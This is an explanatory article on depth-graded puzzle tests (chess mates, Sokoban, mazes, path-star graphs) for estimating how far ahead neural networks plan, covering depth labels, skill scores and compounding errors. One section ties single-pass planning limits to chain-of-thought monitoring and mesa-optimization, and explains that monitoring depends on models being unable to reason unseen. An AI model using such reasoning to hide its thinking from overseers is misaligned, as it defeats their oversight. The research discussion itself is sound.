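# Puzzles Graded by Search Depth as Tests of How Far Ahead a Neural Network Looks

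## What the test is and what it is meant to measure

A depth-graded puzzle test estimates how many steps ahead a neural network looks when it picks a move. Researchers label each puzzle with the number of steps a solver must look ahead to find the right first move. They then give the network increasingly deep puzzles and record the depth at which its success rate falls. They use that depth to estimate the network's planning horizon, the largest number of steps ahead whose consequences affect its current choice. Chess problems are the most familiar material, but warehouse puzzles, mazes and small artificial graphs also work.

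*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical chess example. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. No other first move wins. Someone who looks only as far as Black's reply will reject the knight move, because it seems to lose the knight for nothing until White's second move.

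Chess players call this a mate in two, since White needs two moves. A move by one side is a ply, and a mate in n takes 2n − 1 plies, so this one takes three. The possible lines of play form a search tree, which starts at the present position and branches for each legal move, then for each reply, and so on. The number of choices at each point is the branching factor. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put it at about 30 for a typical chess position. At that rate, the tree for a mate in two has 27,000 three-ply lines, and the tree for a mate in five has about 20 trillion nine-ply lines.

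No program can follow every line of chess to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position without looking further, which is called static evaluation. Shannon's rough version mostly counts material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. His program then uses minimax search, working back from the stopping points on the assumption that White always picks the move with the highest value and Black the reply with the lowest. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave them worth +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first.

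When that search is applied to the knight sacrifice, material is unchanged after one ply, White is three points down after two, and White has delivered checkmate after three. A search that counts material and recognises checkmate therefore needs three plies to choose the sacrifice. The puzzle's required depth is the fewest steps that a stated search procedure must look ahead to pick the correct first move. This depth depends on the procedure, because a search with a better static evaluation could favour the sacrifice sooner. Researchers also don't all label depth in the same way.

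Many of the networks tested this way run no search program. A policy network maps a position directly to probabilities over moves. One run of a network from input to output is called a single pass. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally adds a search on top. With the search removed and one pass per position, the network still rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Language models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning (also called chain of thought) lets a model try a line, find that it fails and try another. Testers who want to know what a model can work out in a single pass have to switch it off. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) did this by setting the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to none.

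### Four kinds of puzzle

In a **mate in n** puzzle, the attacker must force checkmate within n moves whatever the defender does. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) used the ordinary form of this test, giving a later Leela policy network called BT4 20,000 Lichess puzzles at each length from mate in one to mate in four, and 5,000 at mate in five, where fewer puzzles exist.

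In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, one box at a time. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes can't be undone. *PACE* (2026) gives the standard example of a box in a corner between two walls, which can never be moved again. Subtler traps make better puzzles. For example, suppose a small room has two boxes and two targets. The first box is against the top wall, with a target immediately to its right, also against the wall. The second box is directly below that target, and the other target is one square to the second box's right. Pushing the second box up fills a target but makes the level unsolvable. The player would have to stand inside the wall to push a box back down, so both boxes are stuck in a row that has only one target. Pushing the second box right also fills a target, and leaves the first box free to slide into place. Because either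 push fills one target, a solver that counts filled targets has to look at the second push to tell them apart.

Levels in actual use are larger. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses four boxes on an 8×8 grid.

Suppose a maze corridor splits in two. The left passage heads towards the exit but hits a dead end after four squares, while the right passage turns away from the exit and reaches it after nine, so the rule "go towards the exit" picks the wrong passage. A solver can rule out the left passage by following it to its end, so the required depth is four, although the solution length, the number of moves in the full solution, is nine. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses mazes with this kind of structure, 10×10 grids of narrow corridors and dead ends. A wrong turn in a maze only wastes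 time, unlike a wrong push in Sokoban, which can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network that enters dead ends and walks out again will still finish, so a test of lookahead has to score the choice at the fork as well as whether the network reaches the exit.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed **path-star graphs** as a minimal task that needs lookahead. Each graph has a centre node with k branches, and each branch is a chain of m further nodes. The solver receives a list of all the links, the centre, and a target at the end of one branch, and must find the branch that leads to the target. For example, a graph with k = 2 and m = 3 has seven nodes. If the centre is 4 and the branches are 4–9–1–6 and 4–2–7–5, the solver might receive the target 5 and the links in this shuffled order: 7–5, 4–9, 1–6, 2–7, 9–1, 4–2.

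Nodes 9 and 2 look the same from the centre because the labels are arbitrary and the branches are equally long, so a solver that looks only at the centre's neighbours can do no better than chance. Working backwards from the target is easy, because 5 links to 7, 7 links to 2, and 2 links to the centre, so the answer is 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the whole path, whereas Xu and colleagues ask only for the first node, since the rest follows from it. They also leave out m = 2, where the answer is the node linked to the target and a network can copy it from the list.

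A step means something different in each family of puzzles, so a horizon of five in one can't be carried over to another. A path-star graph branches only at the centre, and with two arms (k = 2) of five nodes each (m = 5), it has ten nodes to keep track of besides the centre. Five plies of chess produce about 24 million lines, using Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves per position.

### From success and failure to a horizon

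Success at depth d supports a lower bound: the horizon is at least d. The right first move looks no better than its rivals until d steps out, the reasoning goes, so a network that keeps finding it must be using what happens there. Failure at depth d supports an upper bound: the horizon is less than d, since a network that took account of consequences d steps away would have got these puzzles right. Suppose a network solves mates in three and fails at mates in four, and the required depth is the full length of the mate. Its horizon would then be at least five plies and less than seven. (Real success rates rarely drop that cleanly, so the bounds also depend on a choice of score.)

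A single case can make the lower bound look very persuasive. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to mark the next move on a picture of a chessboard. In one puzzle absent from its training data, White could take an undefended rook with the queen. The model instead offered the queen as a sacrifice on two consecutive moves, then mated with a rook on the third. It drew each move separately, without searching or drawing later moves.

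The lower bound may fail if the network can use a shortcut, meaning a rule or remembered pattern that gives the right answer without any information from the required depth. Shannon described two extreme examples in 1950. The first is a rule for Nim, a game where players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary and stacked in a column, the player to move is in a losing position when every binary place holds an even number of ones. A machine with this rule can play perfectly by checking only the positions one ply away, however long the game still has to run. The second is a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every chess position, which would need no lookahead but could not be built because there are roughly 10^43 positions. Razlighi and colleagues open with a remark attributed to the chess champion José Raúl Capablanca, "I see only one move ahead, but it is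 always the correct one," which fits both cases.

A network has not memorised the answer to every position, but it may well have memorised some positions and mating patterns that recur in its training data. Razlighi and colleagues tested for the simplest form of this, which is copying the move from the most similar training position. On 1,001 unseen puzzles that involve sacrifices, their image model found the right move 46.3% of the time, while copying found it 16.4% of the time. The model therefore does more than copy, but it could be following the consequences of moves or using learned patterns more general than any one stored position.

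The upper bound has a different weakness, because networks can fail for many reasons besides not looking far enough ahead. *CubeBench* (2025) graded cube puzzles by depth and found that the pass rate of language-model agents fell to 0.00 at depth 8 in every setting. It interprets this as a limit of planning, and more specifically as a failure to keep track of the puzzle's state over many moves. But an agent that looks far enough ahead could still lose track of the state and have a pass rate of zero.

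### Three things "horizon" can mean

The upper bound is even harder to interpret because it is unclear what it bounds. It could be a limit on what the architecture could compute with the best possible weights. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass performs a fixed amount of work. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a study of networks with directly programmed weights, points out that such a pass cannot run again on its own output as a minimax search does. In two of its comparisons, the networks went from near-total dominance to a win rate of zero when the opponent was given two to four plies of search. The fixed number of layers rules out search of unlimited depth in one pass, but the network could still carry out a fixed number of lookahead steps across those layers.

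A trained network can look much less far ahead than its architecture allows. Xu and colleagues trained language models on path-star graphs of one depth at a time. Models trained directly on depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models that had trained at depth five went on to succeed at depths up to eight. The failures at depth six therefore don't show that the architecture was too shallow, since the same kind of network succeeded at that depth after training on an easier one.

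The same network might recognise the solution to one mate-in-three puzzle and work out the next by looking ahead. A success rate averages over both cases, and a tester who sees only the moves can't tell which occurred. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They started from 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500 in which lookahead seemed most likely. Bush and colleagues similarly note that other mechanisms might produce the planner-like behaviour of a Sokoban agent, so they looked for plans inside the network.

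### Why people want the number

Two kinds of argument about AI systems depend on how far ahead a model can look, and they need opposite bounds. One concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intentions. Monitoring works only if the model can't do the complicated part of its reasoning without writing it down, so its defenders want an upper bound on what the model can do in a single pass. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, with worked examples in its prompt, reached seven steps on path-star graphs, and they count such limits in favour of monitoring. To support monitoring, though, a bound has to hold for whatever later training might bring out, not just for one training run.

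Anyone arguing that a system will pursue long-range aims needs a lower bound on how far ahead it looks, because the argument depends on distant consequences already affecting what the system does now. Jenner and colleagues mention a related worry, mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself performs some form of optimization, and they suggest Leela as a toy setting for studying it. They also caution that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Even firm evidence that a system looks only a short way ahead would not rule out its reaching distant goals, since Nim shows that a player with a good enough evaluation can do so while checking only the next step.

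## How a puzzle gets its depth label

The depth a puzzle requires depends on how the search scores the positions where it stops, so a formal definition has to include the static evaluation, v. Let V(s, d) be the score of position s, from the solver's side, after a search of d further steps. If the game is over at s, V(s, d) is the actual result. Otherwise, V(s, 0) = v(s), and for d > 0, V(s, d) is the highest V(s′, d − 1) among the positions s′ reachable in one move if the solver is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

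A d-step search plays the move with the highest V(s′, d − 1). The required depth under v is the smallest d at which that move is correct. If several moves tie for the highest score, all of them must be correct, since otherwise a search could get credit for choosing a correct move by chance.

If v scores every unfinished position 0, the right move in a mate in n looks no better than the others until the search reaches checkmate. The required depth is therefore 2n − 1 plies, though it can be less if every other move lets the opponent mate first. A perfect v gives the true outcome of every position and the number of moves until that outcome, so the search only has to compare the positions one ply away, and every puzzle has a required depth of 1.

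Practical evaluations fall in between. For example, a mate in three whose first move also captures an undefended queen needs five plies under the blank evaluation but only one under an evaluation that counts material, because no other move gains as much immediately.

A trained network may have learned its own evaluation, and the tester doesn't know how good it is. Suppose a material count gives a puzzle a label of seven, but the network has learned to recognise that kind of mating attack from the position one ply ahead. Solving the puzzle then doesn't show that the network looks at least seven plies ahead. Conversely, if a strong engine gives a puzzle a label of one, a network with cruder judgement might have to look five plies ahead to find the same move, so its failure doesn't show that it looks less than one ply ahead.

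In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) used a similar definition to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Their static evaluation of a position is the average reward from finishing the episode with random actions. They call an environment k-QVI-solvable if k steps of lookahead on top of that evaluation are enough for optimal behaviour. (QVI stands for Q-value iteration, the operation that adds each further step.) One step was enough in about two-thirds of the 155 game and gridworld environments they analysed.

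One of their examples shows how much the evaluation matters. An agent earns a point for each correct action but receives all its points at the end of T steps. A search that ignores everything beyond its last step must look all T steps ahead, since no reward arrives earlier. If the search instead completes each line with random play, it only has to look one step ahead, because the correct first action leads to a score at least one point higher on average.

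Random play can also rank actions correctly but need too many runs to be practical. If only one sequence of T actions earns anything, the right first action still has the highest average, but with A actions available at each step, only one random run in A^(T − 1) succeeds after it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an effective horizon, the smallest value of k + log_A(m) over all search depths k, where m is the number of random runs per line that a search to depth k needs to have an even chance of finding the best policy. The effective horizon is about T in the example with a single winning sequence, but grows only with the logarithm of T in the example with delayed points.

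### Labels for chess and Connect Four

A puzzle's required depth under the blank evaluation is its distance to mate. This measure has a clear meaning, but it covers only puzzles that end in mate. Razlighi and colleagues tested their image and video models on 10,000 chess puzzles from Lichess, and 2,200 of those end in mate. In most of the others, the solver wins material or gains some other decisive advantage.

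Solution length is available for all of them, because each Lichess puzzle comes with a recorded line of best play. In the same set, 859 solutions have one move by the solver, 4,547 have two and 4,594 have three or more. This label can be too high, as the queen capture above shows. It can also be too low, because a solver has to reject the wrong moves as well as find the right one. Suppose White can either safely win a rook or take a queen and be mated in three. The recorded solution might be one move long, but a search that counts material will rate taking the queen higher until it reaches Black's checkmate at the sixth ply (assuming that Black's attack wins nothing back on the way).

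A puzzle's human rating reflects how well people do on it. The test set of Razlighi and colleagues contains puzzles rated from below 1000 to above 2500, each with at least 200 plays and a fairly settled rating. But people miss moves for reasons other than depth. A backward queen move can be hard to notice at one ply, and an experienced player may know a five-move mating pattern by heart. Ratings also depend on how human solvers evaluate positions, which is no easier to inspect than how a network does.

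For small games, a program can compute the exact distance to a forced win. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. Razlighi and colleagues used an exact solver to group won positions by the number of moves the winner still needs, up to a group of 12 or more. Twelve moves by one side take 23 plies. This distance measures how long the win takes, but a player may not need to look that far ahead to avoid throwing it away. In one of their hard positions, six of the seven columns keep the win, so a random choice would succeed six times out of seven.

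### The shallowest engine depth that plays the answer

Razlighi and colleagues regard rating and solution length as rough proxies for search depth, so they labelled their puzzles with a chess engine. They ran Stockfish 19 on each position at depths up to 30, with one processor thread and a fixed amount of memory. The label is the shallowest depth at which the engine's best move is the puzzle's answer.

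| Shallowest depth | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 |
| 2–3 | 1,246 |
| 4–5 | 537 |
| 6–9 | 317 |
| 10–30 | 145 |

Stockfish did not play the recorded answer to the remaining seven puzzles at any depth. Six of them are mate-in-one puzzles in which another move also gives mate.

More than three-quarters of the puzzles have the lowest possible label, including at least 6,889 whose recorded solutions take two moves or more. Razlighi and colleagues tested whether this means Lichess puzzles need little lookahead, using a rule that, unlike Stockfish at depth 1, looks only one ply ahead. The rule plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check. It found 42.3% of the answers that Stockfish plays at depth 1.

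Stockfish does better partly because it searches beyond one ply. When its main search ends, a quiescence search follows captures until the position is quiet enough for the engine to evaluate. Say White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. After one ply White is a pawn ahead. The quiescence search adds the recapture, which leaves White eight points down, so the engine rejects the move at "depth 1" after searching two plies. When both sides have several pieces aimed at one square, the quiescence search may follow five or six captures.

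The evaluation itself also contains the results of search. Since version 16.1, Stockfish has relied entirely on neural networks to score positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the original network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network's output predicts what a deeper search would return, so a depth-1 search that uses such a network benefits from the searches used to train it. A tested chess network may have acquired its evaluation in a similar way.

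According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion positions of evaluation data from Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose policy network Jenner and colleagues studied. Stockfish 19 has a newer network architecture, but if its training data also came from Leela, anyone who tests a Leela network on puzzles with these labels is grading it partly against Leela's own evaluations.

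Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, defines depth as the counter of a loop that repeats the search with a higher setting each time. It warns that this counter has "no simple connection to the actual depth searched", so depths above 1 are not ply counts either. The engine extends some lines, usually by a ply, and cuts others short when the moves look unpromising. Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* therefore calls the number nominal. A puzzle labelled 6 is one that Stockfish solved on the sixth setting, but the line that decided it may have been much longer than six plies.

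The labels are also noisy, at least at shallow depths. Rotating a board without pawns or castling rights by 180 degrees doesn't change who is winning, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stockfish can score the two versions differently at depth 10. A puzzle and its rotated copy could therefore get different labels. Hu, Cao and colleagues discarded pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.8 of a pawn, and they describe earlier work that found the engine much more consistent in deeper searches. Stockfish might also choose the answer at depth 1, choose another move at depth 2 and choose the answer again at depth 9, and the label would still be 1. A stricter label would be the depth from which Stockfish always chooses the answer.

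Still, the engine label picks out puzzles that people find hard. The 462 puzzles at depth 6 or more have an average rating of 2232, against 1649 for the others. The engine label also covers puzzles that don't end in mate, which can't be labeled by distance to mate.

### Lookahead in graphs

In an artificial graph the node names are arbitrary, so there is much less for a static evaluation to work with, and a label can come from the structure alone. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave networks a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and asked for the next node on the way. They define the lookahead of such a problem as

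L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that are otherwise separate from P, and the bars stand for length in links. A solver can settle the question either by reaching the goal or by following every alternative until it runs out, and L is the length of whichever takes fewer steps. The forked maze described earlier, with a dead end after four squares and an exit after nine, has L = min(9, 4) = 4. A path-star graph has L = m, because all its branches have m nodes.

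The formula doesn't cover a start with only one link, because there are no alternatives to measure. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles this case with an algorithm that searches outward from the start, one layer of nodes at a time, and records which of the start's neighbours leads to each node. The algorithm stops when it reaches the goal, or when every node in the current layer traces back to the same neighbour. L is the number of layers searched by then.

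Take a chain of 1,000 nodes with the start at one end and the goal at the other. The path is 999 links long. The first layer contains only node 2, so every node in it trivially traces back to the same neighbour, and the algorithm stops with L = 1. There was never a choice to make. Now attach a second branch of 999 nodes to the start. The path to the goal is still 999 links long, but neither branch ends before the search reaches the goal, and L jumps to 999. With a second branch of only ten nodes, the formula gives 10 and the algorithm gives 11, since the algorithm needs one more layer to find that the short branch has stopped. (The maze likewise goes from 4 to 5.)

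Writing out the whole path along the chain still takes 999 correct steps, and a model can lose its place at any of them. Rameshkumar and colleagues included chains up to a depth of 1,536 in their DeepRD dataset for this reason. Language models that wrote out their reasoning failed on long chains, and a short horizon can't explain those failures because L is 1.

Large graphs can also have very little lookahead. In the hard set of NLGraph, a benchmark of graph questions for language models, graphs have at least 26 nodes, and any two nodes are linked with a probability of at least 0.3. The average path length in a random graph with N nodes and link probability p is about (ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5, which is 1.8 for N = 26 and p = 0.3. Lookahead can't exceed path length, so the average problem in the hard set needs fewer than two steps of lookahead. Saparov and colleagues found the same with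 sparser graphs. In their sample of 10 million random graphs with 41 nodes, L was typically 1 or 2, and values above 6 were extremely rare.

Deep problems therefore have to be built on purpose. Saparov and colleagues start with a chain of L links from the start to the goal and attach further branches of length L or L + 1 to the start. At that stage every node except the start has one incoming link, so a solver could trace the path back from the goal without meeting a fork. To block such heuristics, they add a chain that leads into the start, add extra nodes with several incoming and outgoing links, and then shuffle the node names. Rameshkumar and colleagues use a similar recipe and undo any addition that would change L. They also vary B, the number of links that leave the start, so a random guess at the first step is right with probability 1/B. DeepRD combines values of L from 2 to 800 with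 B = 2, 4, 8 and 16.

L is still based on a search that moves forward from the start one link at a time, but a network can search differently. Saparov and colleagues found trained transformers that extend paths from every node at once and can cover more than one link per layer, so a lookahead of 8 doesn't imply eight layers of computation.

### Moves, pushes and dead ends

Sokoban levels have no standard depth label, and the two obvious candidates, moves and pushes, can differ widely. A move is any step the player takes, and a push is a step that shifts a box. The two-box level described earlier takes two pushes. If the player starts just to the left of the second box, it takes five moves, because the player walks three steps to get around to the first box. In a larger warehouse, the same two pushes might take 40 moves. The push count is closer to what a planner has to work out, since walking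 never makes a level unsolvable.

Even so, a long series of pushes may involve no decisions. A box in a corridor six squares from its target needs six pushes, and after the first the solver can only continue. Counting only choice points, the positions where more than one push is possible, leaves out these forced pushes. But the count doesn't measure how far ahead a solver must look at each choice point, which again depends on the evaluation. Suppose one of the available pushes puts a box into a corner that isn't a target. If the evaluation detects stuck boxes, the search rejects that push after one step. If the evaluation only counts filled targets, the other boxes can still fill theirs, and the mistake may not show until the search reaches the last push of the correct solution.

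In a maze, the corresponding quantity is dead-end length, which is how far a solver must follow a wrong passage to reach its end. If there are several wrong passages, the longest one counts, or the distance to the exit if that is shorter. In ordinary mazes, a solver can sometimes recognize a wrong passage before reaching its end, for example because it is narrower or heads away from the exit. To avoid this, Razlighi and colleagues designed a fork with two mirror-image corridors and a single wall k cells down one of them, where k ranges from 1 to 12. Each map is paired with one that has the wall in the other corridor, so a network that ignores the wall gets exactly half of the maps right.

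Solver expansions, the number of positions a search program examines before it finds a solution, measure the program's work, not the puzzle's depth. For example, the shortest route takes 18 steps both in a winding corridor and in an empty 10×10 room with its entrance and exit in opposite corners. A breadth-first search examines 19 squares in the corridor and all 100 in the room. But the room has 48,620 shortest routes, and any step towards the exit lies on one of them, so the room's required depth is 1 if the evaluation is the distance to the exit.

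### Forced replies and wide choice

A depth label records the length of a line but not the number of lines to search. If the attacker in a mate in five has three checks to consider at each turn and the defender always has a single legal reply, the puzzle is nine plies deep and contains 3^5 = 243 lines. A mate in two with 30 legal moves at every ply is only three plies deep but contains 30^3 = 27,000 lines. A person may well find the longer mate easier, and a network might too.

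Laidlaw and colleagues convert a number of random runs into steps by taking its logarithm, with the number of actions as the base. By the same conversion, at 30 moves per ply, 243 lines amount to about 1.6 plies of ordinary chess. Distance to mate is nine plies whatever the replies are. The engine label partly reflects how few lines there are, because the extensions described in the Stockfish glossary include extra depth for checks. A forced line can therefore get a label lower than its length in plies.

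Graphs let a tester set depth (L, the number of nodes per branch) and width (B, the number of branches) separately, but raising L also changes either the graph's size or the odds of guessing correctly. If B stays at 2 while L rises from 5 to 40, the graph grows from 10 nodes to 80, and a network may fail because it can't keep track of them all. If the total stays at 80 nodes, the same rise in L requires cutting B from 16 to 2, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in 16 to one in two.

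## Turning success rates into an estimated horizon

Some correct answers are lucky guesses, and guesses succeed more often on path-star graphs with fewer branches. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.625 with five.

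If a network either solves a puzzle outright or guesses evenly among all the branches, the skill score is the share of puzzles it solves outright. With two branches per puzzle, a network that solves 40 out of 100 and guesses on the other 60 will get about 30 of those right, for a total of about 70 correct answers and a skill score of about 0.4. But a network can also narrow the choice without solving the puzzle. One that always rules out three wrong branches out of five and guesses evenly between the other two has a skill score of 0.375, although it solves no puzzle outright.

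Skill can also fall below zero, because the formula assumes that even a guesser names a neighbour of the centre. A network that traces the path back from the target but stops one node short names a node on the right branch, yet its answer counts as wrong. When Xu and colleagues tested the language model Qwen 2.5-7B on graphs deeper than those it was trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes on the right branch. They conclude that it finds the branch but fails to finish the trace. They may be right, but a network could also make such errors without any lookahead by naming the node next to the target, which is on the right branch too.

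In chess, the choice of baseline matters more than the correction for luck. A random legal move is right in 5.5% of the test puzzles that Razlighi and colleagues used, while their one-ply rule, which looks for a mate, a capture or a check, is right in 38.0%. If the baseline's accuracy replaces 1/k in the formula, a network with 60% accuracy has a skill of 0.58 relative to random moves and 0.35 relative to the rule. A test of lookahead should use the rule as its baseline, since a network can match the rule's accuracy by looking only one ply ahead.

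### When a depth counts as passed

Xu and colleagues test each depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and count it as passed if the network beats chance with any of them. They call this measure latent planning capacity (LPC). For a network π at depth m,

LPC(π, m) = 1 if max over k of [skill(π, k, m) − τ(k, N)] ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here τ(k, N) is the lowest skill that rules out guessing on N puzzles. It comes from a one-sided binomial test at a significance level of 10^-5, so a guesser would do that well at most once in 100,000 tries. With ten branches and 100 puzzles, guessing would give about 10 correct answers, and the network needs 26, which is a skill of 0.178.

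Under this rule, a guesser passes at most once in 20,000 tries, even with five chances at each depth. But a network can pass while getting 74 of 100 puzzles wrong at one branch factor and failing completely at the other four. After training at depth five, Qwen 3-32B had a skill of 0.99 with four and with five branches and about 0 with two, three and ten, so depth five counts as passed. Requiring success at only one branch factor makes sense if the question is whether training can ever produce a network that plans at a given depth, since one success shows that it can.

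The passing score also depends on the number of puzzles. With two branches and 100 puzzles, the binomial test requires 72 correct answers, a skill of 0.44. With 2,048 puzzles, it requires only about 55%, a skill of just under 0.1. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 puzzles per setting for the Qwen models but only 100 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, to save money. With two branches, a Qwen model with a skill of 0.2 would therefore pass, while GPT-5.4 with the same skill would fail.

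This affected at least one result. Without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 failed at depth six. Its skill with ten branches was 0.17, which is 25 correct answers out of 100, one short of a pass. It also failed at the other four branch factors. But its five skill scores together correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, while guessing would give about 138, with a standard deviation of 9.5. That is seven standard deviations above chance, so GPT-5.4 was clearly not guessing at depth six, despite failing under the rule.

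### One curve, several horizons

Suppose a network has the following accuracies on path-star graphs with ten branches:

| Depth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 93% | 77% | 57% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

The estimated horizon is four if the tester requires 90% accuracy and six if the tester requires 50%. The test against chance gives a horizon of eight with 100 puzzles per depth. With 2,048 puzzles per depth, about 13% accuracy is enough to pass the test, and the horizon is nine.

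The 90% threshold is probably better for someone who wants to rely on the network's plans, but the test against chance is closer to the definition of a horizon. If a network is right on 30% of depth-eight puzzles and guessing would be right on 10%, it is using information from depth eight in at least some of them, unless it has a shortcut. The test against chance is also safer for anyone who wants an upper bound on what a model can work out without writing it down, provided the test has enough puzzles to detect weak skill.

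METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) deals with the same problem for a different kind of horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of how long they take a person. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates and reads off the horizon at any success rate p:

h_p = h_50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

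where h_50 is the horizon at 50% success and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is a ninth of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a horizon estimated by fitting a curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had flattened the curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. Occasionally missing a mate in one could likewise lengthen a network's estimated horizon if a curve is fitted to puzzle depths.

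### Errors that build up over a solution

Suppose a network has a 90% chance of playing each move correctly, however deep the puzzle is. It gets through five moves without a mistake 59% of the time (0.9^5) and through ten moves 35% of the time (0.9^10). Its success rate would fall this way on longer solutions whether it looked two steps ahead or twenty.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the network never recovers from a mistake, its success rate falls below a threshold s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With a threshold of 50%, that is 7 steps for a network with 90% accuracy per step and 69 steps for one with 99%. A tester who scored whole solutions might therefore report a tenfold increase in planning horizon when the network had only become more accurate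 at each step.

They also ran an experiment that needed no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. The accuracy of individual turns also fell over time, partly because the models made more mistakes when they could see earlier ones. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further. Errors can therefore build up faster than the formula predicts. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed when asked to add the numbers for four words in one turn.

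Scoring only the first move removes most of this problem. In chess, scoring first moves can give quite a different horizon from scoring whole solutions, because a solver who starts with a mate in four must then solve a mate in three, a mate in two and a mate in one. Suppose a network finds the right first move in 100% of mates in one, 80% of mates in two, 60% of mates in three and 40% of mates in four. If its errors are independent, it completes 80% of mates in two, 48% of mates in three and 19% of mates in four. At a 50% threshold, its estimated horizon is mate in three when only first moves are scored, but mate in two when whole solutions are scored.

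Some testers pool every position in a solution, which also hides how accuracy changes with depth. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested small chess models on 100 puzzles each of mate in one, two and three, for a total of 600 positions where the solver must move. Half of those positions are mates in one by the time the solver reaches them. A network that found every mate in one and two but never the first move of a mate in three would get 83% of the positions right. The paper also reports the share of puzzles solved in full, which would be 67% for that network.

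The compounding formula assumes that all puzzles are equally hard. In fact their difficulty varies, so a network that finds the first move of a puzzle is more likely than average to find the next one. Razlighi and colleagues found that their image model solved 38.3% of puzzles in full, compared with the 33.1% they would expect if its moves succeeded independently.

This can make a network look as if it improves during a solution. Suppose it never makes a mistake in half of the puzzles and plays each move correctly 80% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is 90%, but it gets through ten moves 55% of the time, rather than the 35% expected if it had a 90% chance of playing each move correctly in every puzzle. Of the puzzles where it has made no mistake after five moves, three-quarters are easy, so its accuracy on the sixth move is 95%. Its accuracy rises only because it has already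 failed many of the hard puzzles.

Researchers who study longer tasks have disagreed about whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later concluded that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve can't establish this. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve could come from tasks whose failure rates are each constant but differ from task to task.

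### Two networks with the same scores

Two networks can also get the same first-move scores while looking different distances ahead. Suppose both find the right first move in 100% of puzzles at depth one, 80% at depth two, 60% at depth three and 40% at depth four. One searches to the required depth in every puzzle but makes random slips, and longer lines give it more chances to slip. The other never looks beyond the next position. It recognises certain winning patterns, which cover a smaller share of the deeper puzzles.

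The search network has a horizon of at least four, and the pattern network has a horizon of one. A 50% threshold gives both a horizon of three, which is too low for the search network and too high for the pattern network.

Running each puzzle twice would help to tell the search network from the pattern network. If every puzzle at a given depth carries the same risk of a slip and the network succeeds with probability S, then, as Zhao notes, it solves a puzzle on both runs with probability S². If the network always solves some puzzles and never solves the others, that probability is S. At depth three, where both networks have a 60% success rate, the search network would solve a puzzle twice in a row 36% of the time and the pattern network 60% of the time.

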